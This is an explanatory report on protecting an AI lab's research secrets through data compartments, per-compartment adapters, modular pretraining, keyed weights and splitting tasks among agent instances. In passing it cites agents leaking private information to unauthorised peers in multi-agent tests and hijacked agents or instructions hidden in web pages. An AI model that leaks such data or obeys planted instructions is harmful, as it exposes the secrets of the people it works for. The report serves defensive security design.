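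A capable model may also be able to invent an omitted technique. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tests this by using unlearning to suppress a model's recall of a well-known algorithm, then checking whether the model can recover it with various levels of hints, up to step-by-step guidance. However, the unlearning stage rewards answers that do not disclose the algorithm, so a model that later produces it may have reinvented it or simply remembered it. A laboratory would have the same trouble interpreting a suspicious answer from a model that had undergone unlearning, but it could at least rule out direct recall if the model had never seen the documents.

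### Secrets in another model's transcripts

A model trained on another model's output can learn a secret without being trained on the original documents. Suppose an ALPINE agent repairs a training script. Its transcript, the record of its prompts, commands and answers, is useful for teaching other models to repair scripts. If FrontierOrg adds the transcript to the general model's training data, it also adds whatever the transcript reveals about ALPINE's recipe.

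Deleting the passages that describe the recipe from a transcript would help, but the agent's choices can reveal it too. If the agent sets the same unusual learning schedule in every script, a model that imitates those scripts will learn the schedule even if no passage explains it. A transcript therefore needs the combined label of the agent's context and weights, and any model trained on the transcript inherits that label.

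Some traits can pass between models through text that seems unrelated to those traits, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. In their experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes it, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, and the student sometimes becomes fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and another group found it in Gemma 3.

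The cause is in dispute. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model, so other kinds of training may not produce it. The experiment also concerns a general disposition, a fondness for cats, which affects many answers in the same direction, whereas a recipe consists of particular numbers and steps. The result doesn't show that a student could learn ALPINE's batch size from unrelated text, but it does show that searching transcripts for sensitive words cannot prove that nothing passed between the models. This is a reason to label transcripts by source as well as by apparent content.

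### Where a secret ends

Removing a secret from a model requires deciding what the secret includes, and research secrets have no clear boundary. Suppose ALPINE discovers that training runs fail less often when the learning rate changes in a certain pattern. After training on ALPINE's files, the general model can state the pattern. It may also write better training code because it has absorbed the reasons the pattern works. If FrontierOrg removes only the pattern's exact numbers, the model may still recommend the technique to someone in HARBOR. If FrontierOrg also removes the model's improved judgment, it loses the benefit it wanted from the training.

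Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured this kind of damage to neighboring knowledge. They compared three groups of text: the material to forget, acceptable material from the same field, and general text. For each, they measured how much unlearning changed the sensitivity of a model's predictions to its individual weights. The table gives results for two methods they used to remove hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B.

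| Method | Change on material to forget | Change on acceptable material from the same field | Change on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% |

A test of only the first and last columns would show that both methods hit their target, but the middle column shows that they affected the surrounding field about as much as the target. RMU also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, roughly a hundredfold on the acceptable material. For ALPINE, that material would be the public science of training models, which a research agent can hardly do without.

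Ataee and Triantafillou also distinguish removing the influence of particular documents from removing a concept. A laboratory can list ALPINE's documents, but it wants to protect the concept, which may overlap with things the model learned elsewhere. This makes success hard to test. Deeb and Roger's method requires facts that nobody can infer from one another. They say it cannot measure the removal of a skill such as coding, and much of a research secret's value lies in skills of this kind.

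Overlap also limits the most hopeful result on unlearning. If unlearning lasts only when it barely disturbs other knowledge, it should work best on isolated facts, such as a codeword or a project's start date. A technique that improves the model's general work is the hardest kind of knowledge to remove without disturbing the rest, and the kind a competitor would most want.

### Separating before or after training

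The argument for separation after training is practical. A laboratory can train one model on everything, keep the benefits of shared learning and change its mind later about what to protect. It may also have no choice if someone has put the wrong documents into a training run, because repeating a full pretraining run to remove a few files would be very expensive.

Separating data before training is simpler to justify. If a secret appears only in ALPINE's documents and the laboratory leaves them all out, someone who steals the weights can learn at most what can be inferred from the remaining data. This protection does not depend on the model following instructions, on a key, or on a suppression mechanism continuing to work. It does depend on accurate labels, and the general model loses whatever it would have learned from ALPINE's work.

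*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compares the two directly, using medicine as the unwanted subject. The experiment trained models of up to about a billion parameters after filtering out the most medical fifth of the training data, then measured how much medical text each model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. The paper's own method, also called DETER, alternates ordinary training with short steps of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The results below are for the largest models.

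| Method | Medical text needed to catch up (tokens) | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then RMU after training | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4× |

Suppression during training added a great deal to the filter, and its advantage over unlearning after training, which added little, grew with model size. But the absolute numbers are small, since even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training text. Filtering alone therefore does little to stop someone who has plenty of medical text and wants to teach the model medicine.

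A research secret is different because outsiders have no ALPINE documents to train on. The filter in the experiment also had to classify web pages as medical or not, and it left some medical knowledge behind. A laboratory that labels its files can exclude a whole compartment, except for mislabeled copies and indirect clues. Both differences favor separating compartments before training. There is much stronger evidence that this keeps a secret from someone who has the weights than there is for gating or unlearning.

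Compartment documents usually enter late, when FrontierOrg fine-tunes a model that already has general skills, so removing them need not mean repeating all of the training. If FrontierOrg saves a copy of the weights before that stage, it can respond to a mistake by fine-tuning the copy again without ALPINE's files. The saved copy keeps its old label, and FrontierOrg loses days or weeks of training instead of the whole run. It also needs a separate place for what ALPINE's agents do need to learn, such as a variant of the model or an adapter that only ALPINE can load.

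## Building a separate model variant for each compartment

Leaving ALPINE's documents out of the general model protects them, but ALPINE's own agents then lose whatever they would have gained from training on them. A model variant, which holds the knowledge of some compartments and not of others, can restore that benefit. FrontierOrg has five main options, listed from cheapest to most expensive:

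1. Train nothing on compartment documents and let agents read them in context.
2. Train an adapter for each compartment, which is a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen base model.
3. Copy the base model for each compartment and fine-tune all of the copy's weights.
4. Build a removable module for each compartment into the model during pretraining.
5. Pretrain a separate model for each compartment.

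Keeping secrets in context requires no training, and the controls on retrieval, memory and logs already cover them. But each agent starts with no knowledge of the compartment and can read only a small part of its files. If ALPINE has 2 billion tokens of code, notes and transcripts, a context of a million tokens holds 0.05% of them. Some know-how, such as the conventions of a large codebase, isn't written down in any single passage that a search could find.

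### One adapter per compartment

The usual kind of adapter is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are grids of numbers that multiply the data passing through each layer. LoRA leaves a matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is an m × n matrix, B is m × r, and A is r × n, where r, called the rank, is small. In an example from *SEQR* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025), m and n are 4,096 and r is 8. W₀ then has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters, while B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Training changes only B and A, so a server can keep one copy of the base model in memory and switch adapters between requests.

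*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) used adapters to enforce access rules. The researchers treated each of 21 websites as an access group and trained one adapter on each site's pages. When a query arrives, a retrieval model ranks the adapters by how well their training text matches it, and the software excludes any that the user isn't allowed to use. To test this setup, the researchers gave each model the first half of a page from the training data and measured its perplexity on the second half. Lower perplexity means the model remembered the page better.

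| Base model | Right adapter available | Right adapter withheld | Two best-matching adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

Withholding the adapter removed most of the model's memory of the page. Averaging two adapters did about as much harm as withholding the right one, or more, which is a serious problem for staff with access to several compartments. The design also makes mistakes easy to fix, because if someone trains an adapter on the wrong document, the laboratory has to retrain only that adapter, which in these experiments had less than 0.1% as many parameters as the base model.

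Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, define the guarantee that adapters offer. Let Wₛ be the weights that compartment s's data changed during training, and let S be the user's clearance set. The system enforces access correctly if every answer to that user comes only from the shared base weights and

W_S = ⋃ Wₛ, for all s in S.

A surrounding system authenticates the user and attaches S to each query, so the user cannot change S. In Activate, the simplest version, each domain has one adapter and the system switches on the adapter for the user's domain. The researchers tested this on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that they divided into ten domains. Loading the right adapter instead of a wrong one raised the share of word-for-word correct answers by up to about 50 percentage points.

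Training a separate adapter for each compartment gives a stronger guarantee than gating, which leaves every secret in the weights. If training on ALPINE's documents changed only one adapter, the model cannot reveal what it learned from them unless the server loads that adapter. The guarantee fails if the base model was also trained on those documents, or if the server loads any adapter that a request names without checking the requester's token.

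Software that chooses adapters automatically can also leak. Fleshman and Van Durme warn that a router trained on data from several protected groups could reveal information about them. AdapterSwap's retrieval model has this weakness because the researchers fitted it to samples from every group. SEQR needs no router training because it picks the adapter whose product BAx is largest for the input x, after adjusting for each adapter's usual range. *AC-LoRA*, a design for company chatbots, stores each adapter with embeddings of the documents behind it. It selects adapters by permission and similarity to the question, then uses the similarity scores to merge their outputs. It matched or beat other mixing methods on two datasets. FrontierOrg can usually avoid the problem by choosing the adapter from the agent's token, which already identifies its compartment.

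Adapters can also encode different rules about what to disclose. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train a separate adapter for each rule, such as answering fully or masking personal details, and a token in the request selects which one to use. This suits medical records, where software can hide a name and leave the rest of the answer useful, but a training recipe has no comparable detail to hide.

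### Full copies and separate experts

Fine-tuning a full copy of the model for each compartment lets training change the model more. The copies are also easy to isolate, since each can run on its own servers. The main drawback is that deployment requires FrontierOrg to keep every copy in memory, even those few people use.

Pretraining a separate model for each compartment offers the strongest separation but is far more expensive. *DOMBA* points out that models trained separately for each access level may also be weak because each has too little data. FrontierOrg could reduce this problem by training every model on the same public text and adding one compartment's documents to each.

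FlexOlmo takes a middle course, with large modules that different organizations can train without sharing data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks, called experts. Each data owner starts with a copy of the public model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and trains it alongside the frozen original. Because every expert learns to work with the same public model, the experts also work together when someone combines them later. For a token x, the layer's output is a weighted sum over the k experts that the router scores highest:

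y = Σ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) Mᵢ(x)

Here Mᵢ is an expert and r(x)ᵢ is its score. The researchers tested the design on public web text and seven other datasets that stood in for private collections, including news, code and academic papers. Across 31 tasks, models with up to 37 billion parameters scored on average 41% better than the public model and 10.1% better than models merged by earlier methods. Anyone running the model can remove an expert, along with everything it learned from its data, without further training.

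This would suit an ISL5 laboratory whose teams work in separate facilities, since ALPINE could train its expert without sending its documents anywhere. FrontierOrg would have to protect the router as well as the expert. Each expert's row in the router starts as an average of its owner's document embeddings, so ALPINE's row needs ALPINE's label. In an optional tuning step, each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and ALPINE's list could reveal what it is working on.

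### Modules built in during pretraining

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method meant to produce many model variants from one pretraining run. It was designed to let an AI company offer hazardous skills, such as virology, only to users with a legitimate need. The same method could separate a laboratory's compartments.

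GRAM builds on gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. Ordinary training uses every batch of text to update all the weights, but gradient routing lets each kind of text update only chosen parts of the network. Shilov and colleagues refined it in 2025 as Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which directs what a model learns about an unwanted subject into weights that the developer can later delete.

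In GRAM, each feed-forward block has a large core and one small auxiliary module for each restricted subject. The block's output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

E₁ is the core, and every other Eᵢ is an auxiliary module. The value mᵢ is 1 if part i is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. During training, the label on each batch determines which parts run and which parts change.

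| Batch | Parts that run | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, sometimes with one random module (probability p_cr) | Every part that runs |
| Text on restricted subject i | Core and module i | Module i always, core sometimes (probability p_as) |
| Unlabeled text | Core and all modules | Core and all modules |

Running a random subset of modules during general training teaches the core to work with or without them. The operator can later remove a subject by setting its mᵢ to 0.

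The researchers measured success with a compute ratio. Let L(s) be the loss, or prediction error, of an ordinary model on some dataset after s training steps, and let L⁻¹ convert a loss back into a number of steps. For a variant with loss ℓ, on a dataset where the fully trained ordinary model has loss ℓ₀:

compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ) / L⁻¹(ℓ₀)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps. If a variant predicts virology papers only as well as the ordinary model did at step 60,000, its ratio for virology is 0.6. An ideal variant has a ratio of at least 1 for everything it should know and 0 for everything it should not.

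A small experiment on children's stories, with four topics as restricted subjects, gives the clearest comparison of methods. The last column shows the results after the researchers fine-tuned each variant on a few of the stories it was not meant to learn.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models with filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
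| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuned copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even separate models that never saw a topic scored 0.78 on it, because children's stories share so much language. GRAM scored very close to these models. The adapters scored low on removed topics partly because their base model was weaker, and it also did worse on general stories.

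The main experiment trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a programming language that is rare in public code. Lisp stood in for a niche or proprietary codebase, so it is the part of the experiment closest to a laboratory's needs. GRAM's variants roughly matched models trained separately on filtered data in their knowledge of permitted subjects, their ignorance of restricted ones, and their resistance to fine-tuning. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five variants, one general and one for each subject, while GRAM needed one. With four modules, GRAM can also produce all 16 combinations, the same number as FrontierOrg's clearance sets.

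Plain adapters did as well as GRAM in this experiment, with the same training compute. The researchers warn that the test favored adapters, because there was little restricted text and the models were trained on it only briefly. With more text or longer training, an adapter may be too small to hold a compartment's knowledge.

GRAM did much better than filtering or adapters when labels were missing. The researchers removed the labels from half the training data, so filtering and adapters treated all unlabeled text as general. The average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 for both methods and 0.60 for GRAM. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specializes in a subject, it absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text. This would help a laboratory with poorly labeled files, but the laboratory would still need labels. Unlabeled text also changes the core,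 and the compute ratio is an average over many documents, so it could stay low even if the core had memorized one sentence containing a secret.

Restricted text also reaches the core. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, p_as was 0.5, so about half the batches of restricted text updated the core as well as the module. If FrontierOrg trained GRAM this way on ALPINE's documents, removing the module would leave an unknown amount of ALPINE's knowledge in the core, so a cautious company would still include ALPINE in the core's label. FrontierOrg could set p_as to 0, but the modules would probably learn less. It would also have to set p_cr to 0, because general training with ALPINE's module switched on lets the module influence the core. An adapter on a frozen base avoids both problems, so it is safer for a secret short enough to state in one sentence.

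Separation held up as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models scored lower on removed subjects, and the results for GRAM and adapters stayed close to those for filtering. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above, and GRAM's score on the retained subject was unusually high at 5 billion, which they attribute to its settings. Their largest model is 1/200 the size of a trillion-parameter model. They don't know how well the separation would survive later training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they expect GRAM to add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

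Zhang and colleagues argue that rigidly partitioning a model's weights is impractical because it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge from general ability without degrading the model. GRAM's results are evidence against this for subjects such as virology, which the model could lose with little effect on its other abilities. Roland and colleagues accept the objection for skills that overlap heavily. ALPINE's know-how probably falls in this group, because it concerns the science of training models, which every research agent uses.

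### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Tiered Language Models as a way for developers to publish a model's weights while reserving some abilities for authorized users. A single file holds both the public and private versions of the model. Without a key, the weights work as an ordinary public model. The key lists which attention heads and individual neurons to swap between layers. Making these swaps moves about 5% of the weights and gives the network its private abilities.

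Rearranging a finished model would ruin it, so developers have to prepare for the key in pretraining. Both arrangements train on public text, but the movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement. The public arrangement therefore learns to rely on the other 95%. The developers then freeze that 95% and train the movable weights on private data to minimize

private-data loss + β × change in the public model's predictions

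where β determines how strongly training protects the public model.

The researchers taught a model with 180 million parameters 400 invented biographies, each giving a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. The model recalled all of them with the key and none without it. They then fine-tuned the public arrangement on half the biographies, much as Deeb and Roger did with unlearned models, and it still recalled none of the other half after 100 passes through the data. Applying a random part of the key revealed almost nothing until that part exceeded 90% of the key.

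The method adds little computation for a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway. Training the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step adds about 5%, and the public model needs about 6% more steps to reach the same loss. The key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up 266 KiB, compared with 1.9 GiB for an adapter of similar ability.

The key's small size is also a risk for a laboratory. Everyone who holds the weights file already holds the locked secrets, and the key would pass through a one-megabyte-per-second traffic cap in less than a second. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof that an attacker cannot unlock the model without the key. A simple test of weight sizes could partly identify the movable weights, though not how to rearrange them. The weights should therefore keep their combined label, as with gating.

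The researchers also built a three-tier version in which each key adds to the access granted by the keys below it. This design suits access tiers, but compartments aren't ranked, and FrontierOrg needs a SUMMIT key that doesn't also unlock ALPINE.

### Staff cleared for several compartments

For an engineer with access to both HARBOR and LANTERN, the server could load both adapters and add their outputs to the base model's, but each adapter was trained without the other. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to serve such users. Activate loads both adapters and averages their effects. Merge combines their weights into one adapter in advance. Union trains a new adapter on both sets of documents. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B for users who may access two domains. Each figure is the difference in the share of word-for-word correct answers between a model set up for the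 right domains and one set up for the wrong ones.

| Test material | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous science (WMDP) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| News (RCV1) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Union performed best on every test and kept working beyond four domains. Activate failed badly beyond two domains. Merge outperformed Activate there, but it also got steadily worse as the number of domains grew.

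Union's drawback is the number of adapters. If FrontierOrg allows at most two compartments per instance, it needs 10 adapters, four for single compartments and six for pairs. Each compartment's documents go into four of them, so this takes four times as much training as single-compartment adapters alone. With ten compartments, the company would need 55 adapters and ten times the training. If it allowed every combination of the ten, it would need 1,023 adapters and 512 times the training. If it bars ALPINE and SUMMIT from the same instance, it avoids training the adapter for that pair, which is the most dangerous one.

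GRAM combines subjects more easily than adapters do. Roland and colleagues found that its performance on retained subjects stayed constant when they switched on additional modules, although training had never run all the modules together on labeled text. Adapters generally got worse when added together. The researchers do not yet know why GRAM combines better.

*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better merging formula would fix the interference between adapters. It compared ordinary averaging with a method that averages the directions of the adapters' changes separately from their sizes. The two performed almost identically, so overlap in direction is probably not the main cause. Merged Llama models answered only about 0.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. This is weak evidence of how much merging reduces accuracy, because the paper's results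 are inconsistent about how much a single adapter helps. One set shows an average gain of about 1 percentage point on SimpleQA, and another shows about 12 points on three SimpleQA categories.

The paper also found that an observer could partly tell which domain an adapter came from. The AUC was about 0.65, which means that a randomly chosen example from the adapter's own domain had about a 65% chance of scoring higher than one from another domain, compared with 50% by chance. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues treat this as a privacy weakness. Jayaraman and colleagues used the same kind of measure, got values close to 1.0 and treated them as evidence that access control was working. A high score helps an auditor confirm that the server loaded ALPINE's adapter for an ALPINE researcher. But if FrontierOrg let outsiders question ALPINE's variant because it never recites its documents, those outsiders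 might be able to test whether a guess matched its training data. Only people and agents cleared for a compartment should be able to use its variant.

FrontierOrg can often avoid combining adapters by running one instance with the HARBOR adapter and another with the LANTERN adapter. The engineer, who is cleared for both compartments, then reads both reports. This works less well when every step of a task requires information from both compartments, such as redesigning an architecture to run on less compute.

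### What the options would cost FrontierOrg

Suppose FrontierOrg's general model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and pretraining it on 20 trillion tokens costs $400 million in computing. Each compartment has an adapter 1% of the model's size, trained with five passes over the compartment's 2 billion tokens of documents. If every kind of training costs the same per token, each adapter costs 10 billion ÷ 20 trillion × $400 million = $200,000.

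An adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, because BA is a correction to particular values of W₀. If FrontierOrg updates its general model six times a year, it has to retrain every adapter six times.

| Option | Computing for one base model | Extra weights to store | Computing for six base updates a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in context | None | None | None |
| Four adapters | $0.8 million | 40 GB | $4.8 million |
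| Ten adapters, including pairs | $3.2 million | 100 GB | $19.2 million |
| Four fine-tuned copies | $0.8 million | 4 TB | $4.8 million |
| GRAM with four modules | Little beyond the $400 million run | About 250 GB | Unknown, because later training may weaken the separation |
| Five separately pretrained models | $2 billion | 4 TB | Each of the five needs its own updates |

The figure for GRAM's modules assumes the same proportions as in the 800-million-parameter experiment. GRAM looks cheap because FrontierOrg would pay for the pretraining run anyway. But the modules contain only the knowledge each compartment had when the run began. ALPINE will keep making discoveries, and its agents would need to get them in context or through further training of the module.

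Each full copy also needs its own servers. If hardware that can hold the model costs $50 an hour, each copy costs about $438,000 a year to keep running, or $1.75 million for four. Adapters can avoid this expense by sharing one base model, but only if the compartments share servers. At ISL4, each compartment would probably have its own servers anyway, so adapters would lose most of this advantage.

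The smaller files are also easier to steal. Under the one-megabyte-per-second cap that delays a theft of the full model, copying a 10-gigabyte adapter takes less than three hours. An outsider would also need the base model, but a dishonest employee in HARBOR may already have access to it. The laboratory should therefore encrypt ALPINE's adapter with ALPINE's keys and guard it as closely as the documents used to train it.

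### When a variant beats documents in context

A variant rarely saves enough on reading to pay for itself, so it usually has to improve the agents' work as well. Suppose an ALPINE agent reads 200,000 tokens of background at $2 per million, then works through 99 more steps, rereading the saved text at each step for a tenth of the price. The reading costs $0.40 + 99 × $0.04 = $4.36 per session. Keeping ALPINE's adapter up to date costs $1.2 million a year, or about $3,290 a day, so it would take about 750 sessions a day to break even. FrontierOrg runs 2,000 sessions a day, an average of 500 per compartment, and agents with an adapter would still have to read some documents.

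Training a separate variant is most likely to help when the useful knowledge spans thousands of files and changes slowly. An agent trained on ALPINE's codebase can follow its conventions without looking each one up. Context is better for exact settings, recent results and anything ALPINE may soon revise. A new document is available as soon as someone adds it to the index, and documents in context still work when the base model changes.

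Supplying documents in context also fits need-to-know better than training an adapter on them. An agent can be given just the three documents its task requires, and the log records which ones it opened. An adapter gives every agent that loads it some knowledge of everything in the compartment, and the log records only that the server loaded it. An adapter also takes the tier of the most restricted document in its training data, so including one highly restricted recipe would bar every agent with a lower clearance from using the adapter. FrontierOrg could train ALPINE's adapter on the compartment's ordinary code and engineering notes, and supply the recipe in context only to agents whose tasks require it.

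## Splitting a research task so that no agent sees the whole recipe

Even an agent cleared to read a training recipe seldom needs all of it for one task. A laboratory can split the work into parts and give each to a separate agent instance, so that a stolen context or a hijacked agent exposes only one part. This is difficult because the parts must work together in a single training run.

### The operators at Oak Ridge

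The best-known precedent is the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. According to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*, about 10,000 young women ran its separation machines, called calutrons, and administrators told them nothing about what the work was for. In *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"*, an engineer's oral history, Rockwell (2007) recalls that each operator turned knobs on a panel to maximize a machine's output. Managers said only that the plant was making some sort of catalyst. When scientists with doctorates tried to improve an operator's settings, they usually made the output worse.

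The arrangement worked because each operator could adjust the controls to improve a result without knowing the purpose of the work. People who knew the purpose designed the machines and combined the output. Agents can work the same way, but an agent has been trained on the public research literature, so it is more likely than a recruit just out of high school to guess what it is working on.

### From one recipe to four assignments

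Suppose FrontierOrg wants to try a new recipe on a small model before committing to a full run. Someone who knows the whole recipe has to divide it, so a research director cleared for every compartment involved lists its eight components: the design of a new layer, the code that runs the layer on the company's chips, the data-filtering rules, the mix of data sources, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the final tests.

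Next, she marks the six pairs of components, out of 28 possible pairs among the eight, that an agent must know together. Whoever writes the layer's code needs its design. Filtering is linked to the data mix because it changes how much text each source has left. The optimizer, schedule and batch size make three more pairs, because the best value of each depends on the other two. The last pair is the data mix and the schedule, because the recipe switches to a different mix when the learning rate starts to fall.

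Dividing the components into four groups separates only the last of these pairs. The data instance needs to know only how much text to prepare for each phase, not the schedule itself. The director can now write the assignments.

| Assignment | Compartment | What the instance receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer code | LANTERN | A slow but correct version of "operation K", the size of its inputs and a timing test | Faster code that gives the same results |
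| Data | SUMMIT | Filtering rules, source texts and the amount of text for each phase | Two sets of training text |
| Settings | ALPINE | A service that trains "model M" with chosen settings and reports the loss | Optimizer, schedule and batch size |
| Evaluation | None | A service that scores "checkpoint X" and "checkpoint Y" on any test | Test scores |

*MNC* (2026) applies a similar rule to messages between agents. To arrange a meeting, a coordinator needs one time that suits everyone, but not the reasons anyone is busy. The application or its policy authority, not the receiving agent, decides what each message may contain. At FrontierOrg, ALPINE's owner would approve the text amounts that go to SUMMIT.

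Only some details of a recipe can be disguised. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) sorts protected information by how software can disguise it. Software can encrypt an account number in the same format or replace a name with a stand-in, but it has to rewrite or remove a legal strategy or a medical diagnosis because the meaning is sensitive. In a recipe, project and dataset names are easy to replace, but sizes often aren't, because code tuned for rows of 4,096 numbers may run slowly on rows of 5,120. The reason the company expects the new layer to help has no useful stand-in, so the director leaves it out.

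She should also give the same item a different code name in each assignment. If the settings and evaluation instances both saw the name "model M", a thief who had both contexts could match them.

The instances should not talk to one another freely. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 business, financial, medical and legal scenarios with several arrangements of agents. Even with no attacker, private information reached an added agent that was not authorized to see it. This happened in 35% of scenarios with one coordinator and six workers, 44% with seven equal peers and 50% with a two-level hierarchy of seven. About 26% of turns that requested confirmation disclosed the protected information, compared with less than 3% for every other kind of turn. FrontierOrg's instances should therefore submit files in a fixed format and have no way to question each other.

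This makes coordination harder. *D3MAS* (2025) shows every agent the full task tree so that none repeats another's work. Under need-to-know, only the director and the software that assigns tasks can see the tree, so they have to prevent duplication.

### How secret sharing differs

Dividing a recipe protects it much less than dividing a cryptographic key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way to split a secret number into n shares so that any k of them recover the secret, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

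To share a secret D, the owner picks a prime number p larger than both D and n, then a random polynomial whose constant term is D:

q(x) = D + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Share number i is q(i). Suppose the secret D is 7, p is 11, any two shares should be enough to recover D, and the random coefficient a₁ is 3. The polynomial is the line 7 + 3x, and the first three shares, taken mod 11, are 10, 2 and 5. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. Someone with only the first share knows that D + a₁ equals 10 (mod 11). Each secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one value of a₁, and all those values are equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about D.

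Part of a recipe is useful by itself. Suppose the new layer code makes training 1.3 times as efficient, and the data rules and the settings each make it 1.5 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 2.9 times. A thief who gets only the data rules can train an equally good model with a third less computing power. A thief who also gets the settings can train 2.25 times as efficiently.

FrontierOrg can still protect a stored recipe with secret sharing, by encrypting the file and dividing the key among several people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this for the most sensitive keys from ISL3 upward. But an agent can't improve a learning-rate schedule if it sees only a random-looking share of it. Cryptographers have ways to compute on protected data, but Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider cryptographic solutions prohibitively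 expensive for large models trained across many computers. In practice, the recipe has to be readable somewhere while a job runs.

### Assembling and running the parts

The simplest way to combine the four results is to give them to a trusted orchestrator. Its context then contains the whole recipe, including both ALPINE's and SUMMIT's secrets, so it is the best target for a thief. If FrontierOrg bars every agent from holding both projects' secrets, it can't use this method.

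An orchestrator can sometimes plan work without reading the material. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu et al., 2026) describes a system in which a hosted model writes the program for a task while sensitive text stays inside a software wrapper. The program can pass the text to a trusted local model, whose answer also stays wrapped. A compiler checks the generated code before it runs and rejects it if it could send the text to a file, the network or the hosted model. FrontierOrg's general model could plan a run this way without seeing any settings, although the local model would still see whatever the program gave it.

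RAND's just-in-time assembly, an ISL3 practice, combines the parts of a secret only while a job runs. This doesn't need an agent. The build system can be ordinary software that merges files without interpreting them, so instructions hidden in a web page cannot make it reveal their contents. Just-in-time assembly leaves fewer permanent copies of the secret and shortens the time when a complete copy exists. If FrontierOrg's small tests run for six hours a week, a complete recipe exists for 3.6% of the week. The benefit is much smaller for a full training run, which may keep the assembled recipe on the cluster for months.

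A job service can also let agents run experiments without seeing every part of them. The AI company Thinking Machines offers a public service, Tinker, that fine-tunes open-weight models for customers. According to the *Tinker* documentation, the customer supplies the data, the loss function (the measure of error to reduce) and a simple program that controls the training. Thinking Machines runs the computation on its own processors.

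Tinker's interface, which Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page describes in detail, is a useful starting point for an internal service that hides the model. Tinker itself does not hide it, since customers choose the model by name and can download the trained weights.

| Tinker function | What the caller sends | What the caller gets | What FrontierOrg should change |
|---|---|---|---|
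| `forward_backward` | Training text and a choice of loss function | Loss and the model's probabilities for the text | Return only the average loss |
| `optim_step` | Learning rate and other optimizer settings | A response once the weights have changed | Accept settings only from ALPINE's instance |
| `sample` | A prompt | The model's reply | Allow only the scoring service to use it |
| `get_info` | Nothing | Base model, adapter rank and optimizer | Return a code name |
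| `save_weights_external` | A name and optional encryption keys | The location of the exported weights | Remove it |

With these changes, the service would load the data and layer code itself, so the settings instance could compare learning rates without seeing the model's architecture or SUMMIT's data. Tinker trains only adapters, which would not be enough to test a new layer, but Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server with similar functions that can also train all of a model's weights.

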